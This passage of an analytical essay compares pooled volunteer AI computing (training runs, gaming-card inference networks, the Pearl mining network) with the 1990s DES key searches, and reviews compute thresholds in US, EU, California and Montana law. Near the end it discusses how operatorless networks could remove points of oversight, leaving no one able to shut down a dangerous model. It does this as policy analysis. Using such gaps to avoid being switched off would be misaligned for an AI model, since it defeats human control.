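Epoch AI found, however, that the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall were growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year, and the pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because someone would have to supply the machines.

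Epoch AI's article also put the speed of the largest active pool, the one training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. This speed is probably ten times too high. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI estimates that such pools could grow 30 to 3,000 times before reaching the limits it considers, which implies a starting point of about 10^17. Figures from Lidin and colleagues also imply a lower speed. On average, 17 participants each processed about 12 million tokens every 21 minutes, which works out to 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. The leading data centre was therefore several thousand times faster than the pool.

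Folding@home, which uses donated computer time to simulate how proteins move, is the best guide to the most computing power volunteers could supply. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, many people joined it to help look for drugs against the virus. Long counts more than two million devices, about twenty times as many as the PCs in the last DES search. Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak speed at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to those of GPT-4 or Llama 3.

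This estimate is generous to volunteers. Folding@home's peak was brief, and 1.4 million of the devices were ordinary processors, which are poor at training. Long puts the peak at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about half Epoch AI's figure, probably because the operations can be counted in more than one way. Even INTELLECT-1's data-centre chips achieved only 36 to 41 per cent of their theoretical speed. At that rate, a hundred days at Epoch AI's peak would yield about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Folding@home's work was also easier to distribute than training, because it divides into separate simulations, as a key search divides into blocks.

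Long concluded that volunteers alone could not match the large companies, and that a pool would have to pay its members. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, which together would be nearly 300 times as fast as Folding@home by his figure. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what all those H100s would use at full power. Long has an interest in his conclusion because Pluralis wants to build a paid network like this, but the figures support it.

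Bitcoin shows that money can attract a lot of hardware, but its custom chips, like the EFF's, cannot train AI models. Epoch AI valued the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build a leading AI data centre at the time. Epoch AI forecast that pooled training would not catch up with the largest runs this decade, though it might produce open-weight models that narrow the gap.

### Running finished models on gaming cards

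Inference has more in common with a key search. If a model fits on one graphics card, the card can answer a question on its own, and the question and answer are only a few kilobytes of text. A network can therefore lose machines without much trouble. The head of Evolving Edge, a company in Austin, Texas, said that his network could lose 100 of 250,000 machines "and it wouldn't matter".

That number was hypothetical, but some networks are already large. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, a Utah company, lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics cards active every day. That is about four times the number of computers DESCHALL had on its busiest day, and more than half the number of PCs that took part in the joint DES search of January 1999. In 2026 Evolving Edge was running a public trial, and Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, was about to open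 a similar network. Both targeted small open-weight models.

These networks pay their members, but not much. An RTX 4090 gaming card running all day uses about $40 to $50 of electricity a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Salad charges customers as little as $0.02 an hour, or about $14 a month, and keeps part of that. Owners of better cards earn more, but Tom's Hardware estimated in 2021 that the PCs' owners received only about 14 per cent of Salad's revenue. The volunteers in the DES searches also paid for their own electricity, but they did not take part for the income.

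Inference also has to be fast, because users want answers within seconds, whereas it didn't matter whether a DESCHALL client took 20 minutes or an hour. Far Labs claims a delay of 100 milliseconds or less, but nobody has shown this at scale. If a model is too big for one card, the network has to split it between several and pass intermediate results from one to the next for every word or so of the answer, which brings back some of the problems of training.

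The customer also has no quick way to tell whether a stranger's PC ran the right model or a cheaper one. INTELLECT-2's organisers could check because they had the same model on their own machines, but people mostly rent inference because they don't have the model themselves. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* reports that Far Labs intends to use "proof-of-compute" to confirm that its members have done the work and returned accurate results, but it does not explain how.

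A smaller experiment involves no payment or strangers. Doug Belshaw and Tom Watson run FIELD STATION, which they call an action lab. In July 2026 they planned to join a co-operative whose members run AI tasks on one another's computers. They have since chosen a simpler test, in which a roomful of people run a single model together on the computers they already use (Belshaw and Watson, 2026, *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*).

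### Pearl, a large pool that did no AI work

Backers of the cryptocurrency network Pearl advertised that its members' computers would run AI and secure the currency at the same time. Pearl replaced Bitcoin miners' guesses with the multiplication of matrices (large tables of numbers), which makes up most of the arithmetic in an AI model.

Basu estimated that by the end of May 2026 the network was as fast as 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards and used about 112 megawatts of electricity. He concluded that it was doing no useful AI work. The network checked that members had multiplied their matrices correctly but did not check where the matrices came from. To test this, Basu wrote a program that multiplied random numbers, and a pool of Pearl miners accepted 44 of its results. The protocol's designers had openly stated that miners could choose their own matrices, and Pearl's own reference program used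 random ones.

The miners had good reason not to run AI models. Basu estimated that doing so would slow their mining by 10 to 30 per cent, and at June 2026 prices the owner of a rented RTX 3090 was only breaking even. Checking the numbers' statistical pattern would not help much, because a miner can generate random numbers that look like a model's parameters with very little computation.

The evidence that the whole network did no AI work is good but not conclusive. Basu searched the most widely used mining program for text related to AI software and found none, though he conceded that a programmer could hide it. The program also used less than 4 gigabytes of the graphics card's memory, too little for a large model. He examined 8,012 machines in one pool, nearly all with consumer cards and all capable of running AI models. Judging by the speeds he lists, they supplied only about 5 per cent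 of the network's total speed. Together AI, a company that endorsed Pearl, offered a discounted AI service connected to it but ran the model on its own machines.

Pearl may also have made AI research more expensive. In the two weeks after developers released the main mining program to the public, the price of renting cheap graphics cards on one large marketplace rose by 38 per cent, and the share in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent. Data-centre chips, which few miners used, became 15 per cent more expensive over the same period, so Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that the prices of both kinds of chip would otherwise have risen by the same percentage.

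DESCHALL's server decided which keys each client would test, so any correct work was useful. INTELLECT-2's organisers likewise assigned the problems. Pearl let its miners choose their own inputs and paid them for correct arithmetic, whether or not the results were useful. RSA awarded its prizes only for finding the key, which required doing the search.

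## Government limits on AI computing compared with the 56-bit limit

Under the 56-bit limit, the American government made it hard for companies to export encryption stronger than DES, but it did not forbid anyone to search for keys. Volunteers could therefore attack the standard openly, and RSA could offer them prizes for doing so.

Today's limits apply to computing itself. The United States requires licences to send advanced AI chips to certain countries and customers. The European Union and California place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of calculations. None of these measures bans training a model, however large. A Montana law instead restricts the state government's power to limit people's use of computers.

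| Measure | What it acts on | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES and the export rules of 1997 | ciphers | 56-bit key | exporters of stronger ciphers needed key recovery or case-by-case approval |
| US rule on remote access, 2026 | AI chips in data centres abroad | about 750 H100 chips serving companies from listed countries | suppliers and operators need a licence |
| EU AI Act | AI models on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP of training | developers must notify, test and report |
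| California's SB 53, 2025 | AI models | 10^26 operations of training | developers must publish and report |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act, 2025 | state and local government | none | government must justify restrictions on computing |

### Licences for chips and for renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. It was called the Bureau of Export Administration when it wrote the encryption rules of the 1990s. It loosened its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. Before the revision, the bureau presumed it would refuse licences for these sales. It now considers each application on its merits.

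Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau fears that such companies could train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or spy on computer networks. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

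The bureau set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100s. Each H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If 750 of them trained a model at 40 per cent of that speed, about what INTELLECT-1's chips achieved, they would reach the EU's threshold in just over a year:

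10^25 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 33 million seconds, or about 13 months

California's threshold would take them more than ten years to reach. The American rule limits computing speed, which is comparable to keys tried per second, while the European and Californian laws count total computation, which is comparable to the number of keys tried. The American limit is about four times the average speed of the pool that trained Covenant-72B. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low and points out that an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

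That earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have restricted exports of the parameters of certain AI models. This restriction was the closest modern counterpart to the old controls on encryption software. The government never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the restriction among the provisions that the November rule removed. American officials therefore control the machines that train and run AI models but not the models themselves, whereas in the 1990s they controlled the cipher.

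It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the power to regulate renting. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover the sale of computing time, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The bureau also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

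### What happens at 10^25 and 10^26

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable, and must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected at that threshold, and the extra duties lapse if the Commission agrees. Otherwise the developer must test the model, assess the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware from attack. Open-source developers are not exempt at this level. The Commission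 has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Pooled projects have so far stayed far below 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much training compute to reach it. But the Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and subject to lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training text. INTELLECT-1 fell just short of this figure, and Covenant-72B used nearly five times as much.

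A pool that did reach 10^25 operations would fit the EU's rules awkwardly. The legal duties fall on whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. That would probably be the organisers, who would have to protect computers belonging to strangers and guard the model against theft, even though the project's purpose was to give it away.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, according to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must publish a short report with each release, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents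 within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of a billion dollars' damage, in a single incident. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, so a volunteer pool that passed the threshold would have to do much less than a large company.

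Outsiders will see only part of what the companies report. The state's public records law does not apply to the incident reports, and companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year from January 2027.

Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model falls within them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Outsiders could easily check the 56-bit limit, because anyone who read the published standard could count the bits. Nobody can determine from a finished model how much computing its training used. If a developer publishes the model's parameters and says how much text it used, outsiders can estimate the total. For a closed model, they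 have to guess from the developer's hardware.

### Caps and the right to compute

A cap would go further than these thresholds by making it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing. Neither the EU nor California has one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites a related proposal, from Barnett and Scher and from the United Nations, that governments should keep the option of shutting down the training and use of AI models if the models prove dangerous.

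A cap on training compute would restrict volunteers more than any law now in force. DESCHALL broke no law by searching for a key, but if governments capped training at 10^25 FLOP, a pool that trained a larger model to show that the limit was in the wrong place would break the law. The cap would therefore forbid the most direct test of the assumption behind it. Officials might have good reasons for that, but the DES searches would then be a poor guide to what volunteers could do.

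Some legislators have tried to limit data-centre construction instead. New York's legislature has passed a moratorium on data-centre growth, and the ACLU's *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills* asks the governor to approve it. The moratorium would stop new buildings but not computing on home PCs or in existing data centres.

Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringes their rights to property and free expression. Such an action must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws restricting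 constitutional rights. The legislature based the right on the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. Daniel Bernstein had also relied on free expression when he challenged the controls on encryption source code.

The act's definition of computing resources includes hardware, software, networks and cryptography, so it would clearly cover a DES search on a person's own PC. The act protects use by "invitees" as well as owners, which might include a pool that an owner has lent a machine to, though no court seems to have decided this. It would not have helped someone in David McOwen's position, because the college owned the PCs he installed distributed.net's client on.

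Montana's right-to-compute law has little practical effect on AI limits. It binds only the state, its counties and its cities, and appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Right to compute* (2025), in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. It expressly does not override federal law, which governs the export licences, and it does not affect European or Californian law. The act also lists interests that can justify restrictions, including the prevention of fraud and harmful deepfakes, and requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

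Supporters have described the law as stricter on companies than it is. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, reports in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* that the law requires a mechanism for shutting down AI systems and an annual review of risks. The final text contains neither requirement. The legislature changed the bill's title from "requiring shutdown capabilities" to requiring a risk management policy, as the end of the printed bill shows. The center also reports that Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills in early 2026, and that some New Hampshire legislators wanted to put the right in the state's constitution.

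### The case for treating DES as a precedent

In 1997 the government's position depended on the strength of 56-bit keys, which anyone could test. Volunteers did so on their own computers, without asking permission, and published a result that anyone could quickly confirm. Officials then had to respond to it before Congress, where they made specific claims that the EFF later refuted with its machine.

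AI thresholds also rest on claims that outsiders can test. The EU presumes that 10^25 FLOP roughly separates the most capable models from the rest. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that no such threshold can last. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. If legislators raise it, they miss smaller models that have caught up with older large ones. By Ball's account, models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release in March 2023.

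Models of that size run on a gaming card, so anyone can download one and repeat the tests. Repeating them is probably the closest thing in AI to the volunteers' key search, and the Commission has reason to look at the results because it must keep its threshold up to date. The US government also reviewed DES every five years, and kept renewing it until somebody built a machine that could crack it.

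The test has two weaknesses as a parallel. One person can run it alone, so it supports the case for open-weight models and gaming cards more than the case for pooling. It also does not point to a single remedy, as the cracking of a 56-bit key pointed to longer keys. If a small model turns out to be as capable as a large one, legislators could lower the threshold, measure capability directly, or abandon thresholds, as Ball would prefer.

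Pooling is more directly relevant to another official assumption, that AI training takes place in large data centres. Kryś and colleagues explain that these centres appeal to regulators because they are easy to locate and have few owners. Pooled projects have publicly tested how far training can spread beyond them. By early 2026 they had trained Covenant-72B, which was still far short of the largest training runs.

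DES contestants could also prove that 56-bit keys were insecure without hurting anyone, because RSA had made up the messages. Proving that a model below the threshold could help make a biological weapon would require showing it doing so. Governments and companies can run such tests in private, but a public contest like the DES challenges would spread the danger it was meant to measure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

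The DES key stayed 56 bits long from 1977 until NIST withdrew the standard in 2005, so the searchers only had to get faster until they could find a key in a practical amount of time. A group that wants to keep up with the best AI models needs more and more computing power, because the largest training runs keep growing.

A single success was enough against DES. Once DESCHALL had found a key, nobody could make 56 bits strong again. Releasing an open-weight model is also partly permanent, because nobody can take it back after people have downloaded it. But the model loses value as others release better ones, so a group that stopped after one good model would soon have little influence.

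Any machines the NSA owned for finding DES keys worked as well after the first public search succeeded in June 1997 as before. Users protected themselves by moving to longer keys, which even the NSA could not find by searching. They didn't need to own a share of the NSA's computers or join a pool.

People who have less AI computing than a government or a large company cannot cancel its advantage by choosing a longer key, as they can with encryption. A model that can write software, search for security flaws or analyse intercepted messages does more of this work, and often does it better, when it runs on more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that improves pooled training. Companies already combine data centres to train models such as GPT-4.5, and methods that cut the traffic between distant machines will help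 them do this over longer distances.

The current dispute over the American chip rule is about whether Congress gave the bureau power over rented computing. Volunteers could try every DES key, but they cannot settle this legal question by computation. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, after which the question may go to the courts, as the controls on encryption source code did.

The precedent therefore supports pooled computing much more strongly as a way to check an official claim than as a way to match official power. People who cite DES in favour of pooled AI often want to match official power.

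### Whether pooling should weaken the limits

Kryś and colleagues present both sides of the debate over decentralised AI without saying whether it is good or bad. They distinguish distributed training, in which one company spreads a run over several of its own sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and no central body runs the process. Policy debates often confuse the two. Distributed training strengthens the leading companies, and only decentralised training could give anyone else more power.

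People who see decentralised training as a safeguard worry that a few companies or states will control AI. Individuals and smaller countries would then depend on suppliers who could raise prices, refuse service or shape the answers. Cheap, community-owned models would give them an alternative, especially if the companies that now publish their models stopped. Kryś and colleagues add that people might let a model learn from private data, such as conversations or car records, if the data never left their own machines. Countries could likewise train a model together without sending data across borders.

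Ball argues that policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI, and that trying too hard to control it will drive development out of sight, as in the "War on Drugs". Ball thinks governments should focus on the institutions they will need to cope with widely available AI.

The opposing argument is about oversight. Kryś and colleagues point out that a government can still act on a published model, because running it for many users takes specialised chips, which usually sit in large data centres. A network with no operator could remove that point of control for both training and use. Nobody would be accountable for the model or able to switch it off if people misused it or it behaved dangerously. Kryś and colleagues also expect pooling to spread advanced abilities to more people, and worry that it could weaken thresholds, which depend on regulators being able to see how much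 computing a developer has used.

That fear is about future systems. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, and the large pooled runs since then have had people in charge. Covenant-72B relied on a central validator, and INTELLECT-2 on a trusted cluster and a company, so a government that wanted to stop either would have known whom to contact. The hoped-for safeguard is also still mostly unrealised. Kryś and colleagues estimate that investors had put about $145 million into the field's leading start-ups by mid-2025, so the resulting models may belong more to companies and their backers than to the public.

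Pooled computing can balance the largest companies only if its models stay close to theirs as they advance. A pooled model becomes dangerous once it passes a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help an amateur make a weapon. A pool that stayed three years behind the leading companies would never balance them, but it would reach any given level of danger three years after they did. On these assumptions, pooled models would become dangerous before they could balance the largest companies, if they ever could.

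Those three years also give everyone else time to prepare. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging pooled AI by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what already exists. They think governments may not need to intervene if pooled AI stays well behind the leading models and defences improve. The added risk is small at present because companies offer open-weight models for download that are better than any a pool has trained from scratch. That risk would grow if companies stopped publishing their models while the pools continued to improve.

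How much time defenders need depends on the defence available. DES users had a good defence in triple DES, though many were slow to adopt it. Nobody has found as complete a defence against the harms that worried California's legislators, such as expert help with biological weapons.
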